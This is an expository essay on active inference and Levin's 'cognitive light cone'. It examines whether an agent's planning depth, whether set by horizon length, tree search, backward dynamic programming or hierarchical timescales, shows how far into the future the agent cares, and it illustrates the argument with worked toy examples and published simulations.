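# Temporal depth in active inference: does how far an agent plans show how far it cares?

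## Active inference and the idea of a horizon of concern

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed in neuroscience, chiefly by Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London. In this theory, an agent uses a single probabilistic model of its surroundings both to work out what is happening and to choose what to do. Researchers have used it to simulate animals and people and to control robots. Some models cover only the next moment, while others cover long sequences of actions, and several authors take this difference to separate simple agents from sophisticated ones. One might infer that an agent whose model extends far into the future also cares about what happens there. If so, an agent's concern for the future would have a definite length, which one could find by inspecting the model.

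The idea that concern has a size comes from biology. Michael Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, assigns every living system an "area of concern", a region of space and time, centered on the organism, in which it takes measurements and acts. He draws these regions on one diagram, where the vertical axis is time, with memory below the present and anticipation above it, and the horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space. A tick's region is very small, since it senses and acts only on what is right beside it and has little memory or foresight. A dog remembers a good deal but anticipates little, and Levin thinks nobody could make a dog care about an event two weeks off or several miles away. Humans anticipate decades ahead and sometimes try to change things on the scale of the planet.

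Levin calls the edge of this region the cognitive light cone, after the light cone of relativity, which bounds the events that can influence a given event or be influenced by it. The cognitive light cone in effect marks the largest goals an agent can pursue. Levin uses "goal" as engineers do for a feedback system that works to keep some quantity near a set value, and he makes almost no claims about consciousness. This definition lets him apply the scheme to single cells. Healthy body cells keep organs in repair for up to about a hundred years, far longer than many of the cells live. A cancer cell, cut off from the electrical signals of its neighbors, behaves in ways that may kill its host, and itself, within a year. Levin describes this as a shrinking of the cell's "temporal horizon of concern".

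The diagram is a sketch, though, which Levin calls semi-quantitative, and it includes no procedure for showing that a dog's concern ends at two weeks rather than three. Active inference seems like a good place to look for one, because a simulated active inference agent plans an explicitly specified number of steps ahead.

### How an active inference agent chooses

Active inference centers on the generative model, a probability distribution that describes how hidden states of the world change under the agent's actions and how they produce its observations. Hidden states are features of the world that the agent must infer because it cannot observe them directly. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, build such a model from a few tables of probabilities. One table gives the probability of each starting state. Another gives the probability of moving from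 one state to the next, with a separate version for each action, and a third gives the probability of each observation in each state. The model also contains policies, which are sequences of actions that the agent evaluates as possible plans.

Active inference also represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution. This distribution, called the agent's prior preferences, is over outcomes that the agent treats as expected and so acts to bring about. Prior preferences play the role of reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximize a numerical score. Parr and Friston defend treating wants as expectations by arguing that we would have no reason to shop for dinner ingredients if we didn't believe we would end up eating.

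Given an observation, the agent has to revise its beliefs about the hidden states. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but the calculation is often intractable, so the agent works with an approximate distribution Q and adjusts it to minimize a quantity called variational free energy. For observations o and hidden states s, with the policies left out for simplicity,

F = E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)],

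where P is the generative model and E_Q is an average taken under Q. This quantity equals the surprise of the observation, −ln P(o), plus a term that measures how far Q lies from the exact Bayesian answer. That second term can never be negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise. "Surprise" is a technical word for how improbable an observation is under the model and has nothing to do with being startled. With the observation fixed, lowering F can only mean bringing Q closer to the correct beliefs.

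This handles perception. It cannot by itself rank plans, because F depends on observations and the agent has not yet made the future ones. For plans the theory uses expected free energy, a score that averages over the observations the agent predicts. For a single future step under a policy π, Parr and Friston write it as

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E_Q(s | π)[H(P(o | s))].

The first term, risk, is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy with the outcomes it prefers. The second term is ambiguity, and the H in it is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about what it would observe even if it knew the hidden state. Under a policy with low ambiguity, observations are a good guide to the hidden state. *Sophisticated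 Inference* (2020) gives the example of switching on a light in the dark. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mentions a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can see at a glance whether the keys are there.

An invented example shows how the two terms work. An animal is looking for water, and its preferences put probability 0.9 on a fresh taste and 0.1 on a foul one. It can go to a stream that is clean with probability 0.9, a spring that is clean with probability 0.5, or a muddy pool where the water tastes fresh half the time whether or not it is clean. At the stream and the spring, clean water always tastes fresh and fouled water always tastes foul. The scores below use natural logarithms.

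| Destination | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| Spring | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 31.6% |
| Pool | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 15.8% |

The spring and the pool offer the same chance of a fresh taste and differ only in what the animal would learn by tasting. The stream has zero risk because its predicted outcomes match the preferences exactly. A stream that was always fresh would have a slightly higher risk, 0.11, because risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred distribution, not how little the animal gets of what it likes. This is one way in which prior preferences differ from reward.

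The last column comes from a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one:

Q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the policies π′ on offer. Each policy gets a weight that shrinks exponentially as its expected free energy grows (1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the example), and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. Bad plans thus become unlikely without becoming impossible. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, also subtract each policy's variational free energy inside the exponential, so that a plan gains probability if it fits what the agent has already observed. Their agents then add up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend a given next action and take the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues recommend drawing the action at random from these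 probabilities instead when the aim is to model behavioral data. Agents that look further ahead add up scores like G over several future steps.

Parr and Friston argue by contradiction that an agent should minimize expected free energy (G). An agent that minimized free energy but did not expect its own plans to do so would infer and pursue plans that fail to minimize it, contradicting the assumption that it minimizes free energy. The argument makes G a reasonable choice, but it does not make G simply an extension of variational free energy (F) into the future. Friston, Da Costa and others themselves point out in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) that F is a bound on surprise and G is not. It is safer to regard G as a planning score that needs its own justification.

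### From the reach of a model to the reach of concern

This section distinguishes three lengths of time. Temporal depth is how far into the future a generative model extends. A model can gain depth through long policies, or through nested levels in which one step at a slow level spans many steps at a fast one. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) compares these nested levels to the hands of a clock. Planning depth is the number of future steps that the agent evaluates when it chooses an action. The horizon of concern is how far into the future the agent still prefers some outcomes to others.

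Researchers use the term "temporal depth" more loosely than this. In *Conscious active inference I* (2025), an agent has temporal depth if its model includes plans that span more than one time step. *'Seeing the Dark'* (2018) relates the "thickness" of policies to how far they extend in time and distinguishes this from the depth of a hierarchy. The broad definition of temporal depth usefully covers both, but under it two models can be equally deep for quite different reasons.

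The proposal that planning far shows caring far can then take the form of an argument with three premises.

- Foresight premise: to act for the sake of a future outcome, an agent needs a model that reaches that outcome.
- Horizon premise: the reach of the model fixes how far ahead the agent plans.
- Concern premise: what an agent plans for is what it cares about.

If all three hold, the horizon of concern coincides with planning depth, and anyone who has the generative model can read off both.

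Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, comes close to stating the foresight premise. He argues that no living system can work out what its actions will lead to without a model of the future, because consequences come after actions. This is hard to dispute as a claim about inference, but whether it also covers acting for the sake of an outcome depends on what counts as a model. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, use the word for anything from a full internal simulation of the world to something an organism merely embodies in its make-up and habits. They credit bacteria with a model that governs whether they swim straight on or tumble into a new direction, and that makes tumbling more likely when conditions get worse.

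On that generous reading, the foresight premise is nearly always true, but a bacterium has no list of policies whose length anyone could measure. A strict reading, which requires a model to represent future states step by step, makes the measurement possible but excludes the bacterium, and probably also the organ-repairing cells for which Levin wanted a horizon of concern. The argument needs the strict reading, so it can apply at most to agents that plan in a fairly literal sense.

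Da Costa and colleagues state the horizon premise most plainly. They write that an agent's generative models specify its temporal horizon, meaning how far ahead it plans and represents the world. *Geometry of Friston's active inference* (2018) shows that the modeler can simply choose this horizon for a simulated agent. If the last modeled time step is set to the current step plus n, then n is the future time horizon.

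Da Costa and colleagues also give an example in a T-shaped maze with four locations. One of the two top arms pays the agent $1,000 for every time step it spends there, the other costs it $1,000 per step, and a colored cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. It goes to the cue first, because the cue resolves the uncertainty without risking a loss, and then to the paying arm, so it is certain to end with $1,000. The model has a temporal horizon of two because the task has two time steps. It contains no third move, and therefore no preference about where the agent would be after one. In a simulation, the horizon premise holds by construction, because the modeler sets the horizon. For an animal or a person, the premise is a hypothesis about how the mind works, and it could be false. For instance, someone might know what next year will bring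 and still plan only for this week.

Support for the remaining premise, about concern, comes from Levin, who defines an individual's cognitive boundary as the most distant set of events that it can measure and tries to regulate. He adds that the boundary shows what the system "can possibly care about". He thus links regulation to care by definition and does not offer separate evidence for the link. The word "possibly" also makes the boundary only a limit on care. An agent cannot care about anything outside the boundary, but the definition leaves open how much the agent cares about within it. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, goes further and draws separate cones for what an agent cares about and what it can physically reach.

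The formalism itself gives the concern premise some support. In active inference, the counterpart of care is the prior preferences, which influence choice only through the risk term. An outcome that falls after the last step of every policy gets no score of its own, so the agent cannot take it into account directly. This supports half of what the argument needs, that concern does not influence choice beyond planning depth. The argument also needs concern to extend all the way to planning depth, and the formula for G does not guarantee that. Parr and Friston's notation indexes preferences by time, so a modeler can specify different preferences for different future steps.

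Torresan and colleagues say the literature has paid hardly any attention to how modelers should set those preferences. They compared four agents in a grid world, a simple simulated map of squares. The agents differed in how strongly they preferred the goal and in whether they also had preferences for intermediate points along the way. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how the environment works.

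Pezzulo and Levin come closest to combining the three premises. In their account, organisms' models evolve from flat and reactive to hierarchical and temporally deep. Pezzulo and Levin equate the growth of the cognitive light cone with this widening, in space and time, of what living things can predict and influence. They also say that the light cone captures the size of the things an agent "functionally cares about". Together, these statements tie deeper models to wider concern. In his 2019 paper, Levin lists active inference as a keyword and says that agents scale up from simple feedback loops by minimizing surprise, but he does not derive the light cone from a generative model. Da Costa and colleagues describe a temporal horizon but do not call it a horizon of care.

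Yet they do not equate planning depth with concern, and one of their remarks counts against doing so. They write that the light cone has many dimensions, among them spatial range, memory, anticipation, the variety of means an agent can use, and the set of others within its "radius of care". These are related but need not grow together. A honey bee, for example, may pursue goals across a large area with little temporal depth. If anticipation and care are separate dimensions of the cone, then measuring anticipation provides evidence about care but does not measure it. The three-premise argument is therefore a reconstruction from Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, and Levin, and should not be attributed in full to any of them.

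## How many steps ahead an active inference agent plans

According to the horizon premise, the reach of an agent's model fixes how far ahead the agent plans. In a model with a single level, where every step lasts equally long, that reach comes down to one number. Most papers write this number, which the modeler sets, as T and call it the planning horizon. (Models whose levels run at different speeds are more complicated.) The agent scores each policy at every step up to T and adds up the results. In the version that Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) give in *Branching Time Active Inference*, the total is

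G(π) = G_1(π) + G_2(π) + … + G_T(π),

where the steps are counted from the present and each term is the one-step score, risk plus ambiguity. The sum is already a shortcut. As Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, the full score would compare whole predicted sequences of states with the sequences that the agent prefers. Treating the steps as independent of one another turns that comparison into a sum.

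The sum gives every outcome up to step T a weight of one and leaves out later outcomes. Reinforcement learning often uses discounting, which gives outcomes less weight the later they come, because an endless sum of rewards could otherwise be infinite. Da Costa and colleagues leave discounting out because a finite sum doesn't need it.

Modelers use T in two ways. In some simulations it marks the end of the task, so the agent plans fewer steps ahead as the end approaches. In others the horizon recedes. The agent plans a fixed number of steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans the same number again from its new position.

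### A small reward now or a larger one later

Suppose an agent can take a small reward at step 1, or pass it up and get a large one at step 3. An outcome's log preference is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's prior preferences, plus a constant that is the same for every outcome. The agent's log preferences are 1 for the small reward, 3 for the large one and 0 for nothing, which correspond to preferred probabilities of about 11%, 84% and 4%.

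The agent knows for certain what each plan will bring, so ambiguity is zero and the risk at each step is minus the logarithm of the outcome's preferred probability. If one plan has a higher total of log preferences than another, its expected free energy is lower by the same amount, so the agent can compare plans by these totals.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total with T = 2 | Total with T = 3 |
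|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the small reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the large one | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With T = 2, waiting scores the same as getting nothing, and the softmax gives the small reward a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. With T = 3 and the same preferences, the large reward enters the sum, and the agent waits with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88.

Raising T further, to 4 or to 40, leaves the probability at 0.88, since nothing else happens. Stronger preferences do not make up for a short horizon. If we multiply all the log preferences by five, the agent with T = 2 takes the small reward with probability 0.993, so it is more likely to miss the large reward even though it now prefers that reward much more strongly. Because its choices are partly random, the agent may still wait at step 1. If it does, and it has a receding horizon, the large reward is two steps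 away at its next decision and therefore within its horizon.

### Why looking further ahead costs more

An agent with U possible actions at each step has U^T possible policies of length T. Two actions give 8 policies over three steps, 1,024 over ten and more than a million over twenty. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent with eight actions that plans fifteen steps ahead, which would have to compare about 35 trillion policies.

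The least computationally demanding response is to let the agent consider only a few policies. *Sophisticated Inference* points out that most applications of active inference do this: the modeler lists the allowable policies in advance. The waiting example also used such a list, with two policies. If the list is short, even a large T requires little computation. But the agent can find only solutions that the modeler has already thought of. The methods below let the agent search for policies itself.

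### Searching a tree of possible futures

In the standard scheme, a policy is a fixed list of actions that the agent evaluates as if it would carry them out whatever it saw along the way. *Sophisticated Inference* replaces the list with a tree. The present branches into the possible actions, each action into the observations it might produce, each observation into the actions that could follow, and so on. The agent scores an action u after an observation o by a formula that refers to itself:

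G(o_τ, u_τ) = risk + ambiguity + E[G(o_τ+1, u_τ+1)].

Risk and ambiguity here concern only the immediate result of the action. The last term is the average score of what the agent would do next, over the observations it might receive and the actions it would then be likely to choose. To calculate it, the agent has to work out how each imagined observation would change its beliefs. This makes the agent "sophisticated" in the economic sense of having beliefs about beliefs.

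The full tree is much bigger than the list of policies because it branches at observations as well as actions. For a hundred hidden states, eight actions and fifteen steps, Paul and colleagues put the size of the calculation at about 3.5 × 10⁴³, compared with 3.5 × 10¹⁵ for the standard scheme. The recursive method is practical only because the agent prunes most of the tree. In the simulations in *Sophisticated Inference*, the agent stops following a branch when the probability of an action or its outcome falls below 1/16. One simulation used a maze with 64 squares and five actions, which gave about 10¹⁰ possible paths at a horizon of four and 10¹⁵ at a horizon of six. The agent usually evaluated several hundred of them, which took a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer.

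Pruning makes T an upper limit on planning depth, which the agent may not reach. Suppose the agent in the waiting example judges each action by its immediate score before deciding whether to look further. At step 1, waiting has a probability of 0.27, well above the 1/16 threshold, so the agent follows that branch and finds the large reward. If the log preference for the small reward were 2.8 instead of 1, waiting would have a probability of only 0.057. The agent would then cut the branch and miss the large reward at step 3, even with T = 3 and however strongly it preferred that reward. Paul and colleagues warn that an agent that prunes may miss preferred observations deeper in the tree.

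### Planning backward

Paul and colleagues avoid the tree by planning backwards. Their agent starts with its last decision, one step before T. For every situation it could be in, it scores each action by how well the final outcome would match its preferences, and a softmax turns these scores into action probabilities. The agent then moves back one step and scores each action by its immediate expected free energy plus the average of the later scores it has just worked out. It repeats this until it reaches the present. In the waiting example, the agent finds that waiting leads to a score of 3 at the end, carries the 3 back to step 1, and compares it with the 1 it could take there. The probability of waiting is again 0.88.

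This is dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by solving small parts of it and storing the answers. The agent never evaluates the same future situation twice, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to T. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a world with 100 states (S = 100) and four actions (U = 4). The formulas describe how the computation grows and leave out constant factors.

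| Scheme | Formula | T = 2 | T = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all policies | S × U^T | 1,600 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Recursive tree without pruning | (S × U)^T | 160,000 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Backward dynamic programming | S × U × T | 800 | 12,000 |

All three methods are feasible for planning two steps ahead, but only dynamic programming is feasible for thirty. It requires a table with an entry for every state, which becomes unwieldy when the world has very many states.

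### Growing the model while planning

Champion and colleagues' agent expands its generative model as it plans. It starts with a model of the past and present and adds possible future states by Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the agent follows the tree from the present. At each fork, it favors branches with good average scores, but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds new future states, infers what it would believe and observe there, and scores them by expected free energy. The agent can pass these scores forward along the branches, which gives a method related to the standard scheme, or back toward the present, which gives one related to sophisticated inference.

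The branching scheme needs much less memory than the standard scheme. The standard scheme needs storage proportional to U^T × T × S, while the branching scheme needs (K + t) × S, where K is the number of times the agent expands the tree and t is the number of time steps elapsed. With four actions, 100 states and T = 10, the standard scheme stores about a billion values. A branching agent that expands its tree 100 times at its tenth step stores about 11,000.

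The modeler limits the number of expansions, and the agent can use them on one long branch or on many short ones. It may look far ahead where the prospects seem good and hardly at all elsewhere, so T does not describe this agent well.

### Predicting a whole horizon in one jump

All these methods still predict the future one step at a time. Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, trained a neural network to predict the state H steps ahead in a single jump. Its input is the present state and a description of a second network, which chooses the agent's actions. The first network learns from experience what tends to follow when the second network chooses the actions for H steps. The agent then computes the expected free energy of the predicted outcome and makes small changes to the action network to lower it. It does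 not compare alternative plans one by one, and most of the computation happens during training.

In this design, the agent scores only the outcome at step H. In the waiting example, it would ignore the small reward when H = 3. When H = 4, it would ignore both rewards and have no reason to prefer either plan. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues avoid this problem by using observations that cover a long stretch of time. Their agent controls machines in a simulated car factory, and each observation includes output and energy use over the past eight hours.

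### Simulations that vary the horizon

*Sophisticated Inference* compares horizons of one and two in a T-shaped maze like the one already described. A simulated rat has 32 trials of two moves each. One top arm holds a reward and the other a shock, and the cue is 95% reliable. After the first couple of trials, the reward is always on the left, so a rat that learns this can stop visiting the cue. The rat with a horizon of two confidently visits the cue at first and switches to going straight for the reward at trial 16. The rat with a horizon of one is less sure what to do at first but switches earlier, at trial 10, so it does better by that measure.

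The order reverses if the cue's location is mildly unpleasant, with an aversiveness of 1 compared with 2 for the shock. The rat that plans two moves accepts the discomfort for the sake of what follows, and it switches at trial 12. The rat that plans one move never leaves the center, so it avoids every shock but gets no reward and learns nothing.

A second simulation placed the rat in an eight-by-eight maze in which some squares gave mild shocks. The rat knew where these squares were and preferred to be near the center. It got stuck behind a barrier of shock squares when it planned fewer than four moves ahead, because every short excursion from there looked worse than staying put. When it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest route, which was eight moves long.

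The rat could complete an eight-move route by planning only four steps ahead because it preferred squares closer to the center. Paul and colleagues point out that an agent that preferred only the goal would have to plan all eight steps, since no earlier square would look better than any other. The planning depth an agent needs therefore depends on how the modeler specifies its preferences as well as on its distance from the goal.

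Their own simulations tested both options on grids of 100, 400 and 900 squares, in most cases with 25% noise in the results of actions and in what the agent observed. One agent preferred only the goal square and planned 80 steps ahead, which was more than the best route took from any starting point. It performed about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning method that also learns a model of its surroundings, and did better when the goal moved every ten episodes. Another agent planned only one step ahead but gradually learned to prefer the squares that led to the goal. It also improved with experience, though not as much as the agent that planned 80 steps.

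Planning further ahead eventually stops helping. *Active Inference-Enabled Agentic Closed-Loop ISAC with Long-Horizon Planning* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a radio base station that steers a vehicle along a street and decides how much bandwidth to spend on locating it. (ISAC stands for integrated sensing and communication.) The average combined penalty for tracking error, steering effort and bandwidth use fell by 85% as the horizon grew from one step to ten, and then leveled off. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the agent got nearly all the benefit from planning one second ahead. An alternative controller that steered toward the next target position gained little from a longer horizon.

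In the factory simulation, Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues used a horizon (H) of 300 steps. The agent switched machines on and off to save energy without losing much output. Over a simulated month, it saved 12.5% of the energy and lost 2.6% of production. A conventional reinforcement learning agent with a roughly similar balance saved 9.9% and lost 3.3%. Other settings of that agent lost much less production but also saved less energy. The active inference agent still learned to control the factory well with H = 1,000. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues add that it effectively looks further ahead than H, because training improves the action network across many different situations. So the stated horizon can understate how far ahead an agent's choices are adapted, or overstate it when the agent uses pruning.

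### When planning further maximizes reward

These results come from particular tasks, but Da Costa and colleagues proved more generally when active inference obtains as much reward as possible. Their standard is Bellman optimality, which applies to rules that specify an action for every state and time step. A rule is Bellman-optimal if no other rule yields more expected reward from any given moment to step T, whatever state the agent is in. Backward induction always produces such a rule. It finds the best action for every state at the last decision, then the best action at the decision before it given those later choices, and so on back to the start.

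Active inference can be compared with reinforcement learning by translating rewards into preferences. The preferred probability of a state s is proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R(s) is its reward and β measures how strongly the agent prefers higher rewards. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward. In this limit, if the agent also knows the effects of its actions and infers hidden states exactly, the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal for a horizon of one, but not in general for longer horizons. Under the same conditions, the recursive scheme is Bellman-optimal for any finite horizon because it coincides with backward induction. When several actions have equal expected reward, the recursive agent chooses those that keep the most options open, a tendency related to empowerment.

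The standard scheme fails because it scores fixed lists of actions. For example, an agent might face two doors. Behind the first, it wins a prize with probability 0.7 whatever it does. The second leads with equal probability to a red room, where the left lever wins the prize, or a blue room, where the right lever does. "Second door, then left lever" and "second door, then right lever" each win half the time, so an agent that compares fixed lists chooses the first door. A recursive planner takes into account that it will see the room's color before it pulls a lever, so it chooses the second door and always wins. Both agents plan two steps ahead, but only the recursive planner allows for what it will learn on the way. The schemes agree in the waiting example because the agent knows every outcome in advance.

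These theorems do not show how long a horizon should be. Bellman optimality concerns reward up to step T, so an agent with T = 2 that takes the small reward in the waiting example is acting optimally for its horizon. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that people can run in practice. Da Costa and colleagues note that, to save time, the published version of sophisticated inference does not generally infer states exactly, and that the reward it obtains depends on how accurate its inferences are.

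### When the horizon reflects the cost of computing

The methods in this section change how far ahead an agent can plan, but most leave its preferences unchanged. Suppose an agent can search exhaustively only two steps ahead, and a programmer replaces the search with backward dynamic programming so that it can plan 80. The agent now plans forty times further ahead but still prefers the same goal square, so its greater planning depth doesn't show that it cares about a more distant future.

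In some models, the agent has no preferences about later steps until the programmer adds those steps. The two-move T-maze in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, for example, has no third step for a preference to apply to. But Paul and colleagues specify preferences once, for kinds of outcomes, and apply them at whatever steps the agent evaluates. Shortening T in such a model leaves the preferences in place but stops some of them from affecting the choice.

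One could also argue that a preference with no effect on choice doesn't amount to concern. This fits Levin's definition of the cognitive light cone, which is about the goals an agent can pursue. But the unused preference affects what the agent would do with more computing power. With T = 2, the agent in the waiting example and one whose log preference for the large reward is 0 both take the small reward with probability 0.73. With T = 3, the first agent waits with probability 0.88, while the second still takes the small reward with probability 0.73. Their preferences already differed at T = 2, but the short horizon kept the difference from showing in their choices.

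How much planning is worth computing depends on what other methods the agent could use. Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024), in *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference*, compared an agent that plans backward with one that does no planning and instead learns from experience which action suits each state. In a 900-square maze, where the best route has 47 steps and random movement takes about 9,000, the planning agent learned to find its way within ten episodes. The other agent needed more experience but no computation for planning. When the task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, which requires quick reactions, the agent without planning did best. Its planning depth was zero in both tasks, from which we can infer how it chose its actions but not how far away its goal was.

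## Nested timescales in hierarchical models

An agent can look further ahead by planning more steps of the same length, or by using a model with nested levels, where one step at a slow level spans a sequence of steps at a faster one. For example, someone making dinner might spend half an hour in the state "cooking", five minutes of it in the state "chopping onions", and about a second on each stroke of the knife.

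Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2017) set out a mathematical form of this idea in *Deep temporal models and active inference*. Each level has its own hidden states and its own table of how those states change under each action. The current state of the upper level determines the probabilities of the starting states at the level below, which would be fixed in a model with only one level. The lower level then goes through a sequence of states, and the upper level changes state only after that sequence ends, so it changes more slowly. An upper state can also alter which outcomes the agent prefers at the level below, and therefore which policies it selects there.

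Information also passes upward. When a lower sequence ends, the agent treats its conclusions from that sequence as an observation at the level above. In their 2017 simulations, Friston, Rosch and colleagues had the agent update one level at a time so that the same computer routine could handle every level, but they note that the levels could also update together.

### A simulated reader

They tested the scheme on a simple form of reading. The "letters" are pictures of a bird, a cat and seeds, and each word is an arrangement of pictures in the four quadrants of a square. There are three words, *flee*, *feed* and *wait*, and only *flee* contains the cat. The simulated reader's model contains six possible four-word sentences. The reader has to decide whether the one it is reading is happy or sad, which depends on the last two words.

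At the lower level, the reader chooses which quadrant to look at next, and each look takes about 256 milliseconds. At the upper level, the reader chooses whether to move to the next word or stop and answer. The upper level also has a state for the sentence that stays the same throughout the trial.

In the trial that the paper describes, the reader sees a cat in the first quadrant and knows at once that the word is *flee*. The second word of every sentence is either *flee* or *wait*, and two empty quadrants are enough to identify it as *wait* because the cat could not be in the remaining quadrants. The reader looks twice at each of the last two words and correctly answers "happy", after seven looks at a sentence with sixteen quadrants. It also firmly believes that the first word has a bird in a quadrant where it never looked.

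The reader's beliefs about the sentence persist while it gathers letters, and Friston, Rosch and colleagues compared this to the sustained activity recorded in the prefrontal cortex during a delay. They also made the last word's orientation unexpected in one run and the whole sentence unlikely in another. The simulated responses resembled two known brain signals, an early one that follows an odd sensory feature and a later one that follows a break in a broader pattern. They made these comparisons by eye, using published recordings, and didn't fit the model to data. The comparisons support the idea that brains hold beliefs at several timescales, but they don't show how far ahead brains plan.

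### How quickly the span grows

Adding levels quickly lengthens the time a model spans. The table assumes four transitions at each level for every one at the level above, and a shortest step of 250 milliseconds, about as long as one look by the simulated reader.

| Level | Length of one step | Span of four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 seconds | 1 second |
| 2 | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 16 seconds |
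| 4 | 16 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 5 | 64 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| 6 | 4.3 minutes | 17 minutes |

Three levels cover 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the shortest steps, or 16 seconds. Six levels cover 4,096 steps, or about 17 minutes. Sixteen levels would cover 34 years, comparable to the decades that Levin says humans can anticipate.

Planning over these spans can also be cheap. Suppose the agent has two actions at every level. A flat search over 64 steps faces 2⁶⁴ sequences, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In the three-level model, each level compares only 2⁴ = 16 policies at a time. Over the full 16 seconds, the agent plans once at the top level, four times at the middle level and sixteen times at the bottom, so it compares 21 × 16 = 336 policies in all. (Backward dynamic programming also avoids the explosion.)

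The hierarchy saves this work by leaving most combinations unexamined. At the start, the agent has planned individual movements for only the next second, and it represents the rest of the 16 seconds more coarsely. If a movement in the first second helps only in combination with another in the last, the agent will miss the opportunity unless one of its slower states records the first movement.

This agent evaluates four steps at each of three levels. Its longest plan covers 64 of the shortest steps, but it never evaluates those 64 steps one by one. To describe its planning depth, we therefore have to give the level and the duration as well as the number of steps.

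An agent can also learn its upper level from experience. Rangarajan and Rao (2026) demonstrate this in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, using a nine-by-nine grid divided into five rooms. Their agent builds a successor representation, a table of how often it can expect to visit each square after starting from any other, with later visits counting for less. It groups squares that lead to similar places, and in this grid the groups match the five rooms. The agent then learns a "macro action" for getting from one room to the next and plans its route room by room. If observations in one room are noisy, the agent prefers a longer route that avoids it, because expected free energy penalizes ambiguity at the upper level too.

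### Where the goals sit

Friston, Rosch and colleagues say that modelers usually put prior preferences only at the highest levels. The simulated reader's only preference is to avoid hearing that its answer is wrong, an outcome it treats as e⁴, or about 54, times less likely than any other. It has no preference among the other outcomes, including which letters it sees.

The formula for expected free energy shows what this does to the lower level. If an agent prefers all N possible outcomes equally, the risk term becomes ln N minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Adding ambiguity gives

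G(π) = ln N − I(π),

where I(π) is the information that the agent expects its next observation to give about the hidden state. The best policy is then the most informative one. The reader looks wherever it expects to learn most about the word, and moves on once it is certain enough. Its plans at this level show what it needs to find out, and they show nothing about which letters it would like to see.

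A goal's level in a deep hierarchy determines how coarsely the agent describes what it wants, not how far away the outcome is. An agent with goals at the top level therefore need not care about the distant future. The simulated reader's only preference is at the top of its model and concerns feedback that it will receive within a few seconds.

In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) place goals at every level. In their example, a diner is deciding whether to have dessert. At the lowest level, hunger makes cake attractive. At an intermediate level, the belief "I'm on a diet" favors an apple. At the highest level, the diner remembers that today is their birthday, which may make cake acceptable. Each level sets the starting states and the preferences of the level below. "Eat at a restaurant" becomes a series of smaller goals, such as reading the menu and calling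 the waiter.

In this theory, a separate motivational system determines how much each goal counts by setting the goal's precision, a number that multiplies the log preferences. Suppose the low-level preference gives eating the cake a score of 2, while the diet gives refusing it a score of 3. If the diet has a precision of 1, a softmax makes the diner refuse with probability e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73. If its precision drops to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.38. The longer-term goal now usually loses, even though the model's levels and span haven't changed. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that some habits and compulsions arise when low-level preferences have too much precision, so that higher goals no longer affect what the person does.

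Pezzulo and colleagues offer this mainly as a theory of how the brain is organized. They simulate a game in which a player can accept a low offer or wait up to 16 turns for a better one, at the risk of losing the offer. In one run, the player waits and accepts a high offer on the tenth turn. This shows an active inference agent holding back an immediate response for the sake of a later reward. But the model has only one level, as they acknowledge, so it does not test their account of how goals at different levels interact.

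In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulate goals that do pass from one level to another. Their agent has to visit four places in a maze repeatedly in a fixed order. The places change between blocks of trials, but they always form a cycle of four. The upper level represents the cycle and selects the next goal. A learned mapping turns that goal into a location, which becomes the lower level's preferred state, and the lower level finds the way there. A full cycle takes about 32 moves on average if the agent makes no mistakes, so one step at the upper level covers about eight at the lower.

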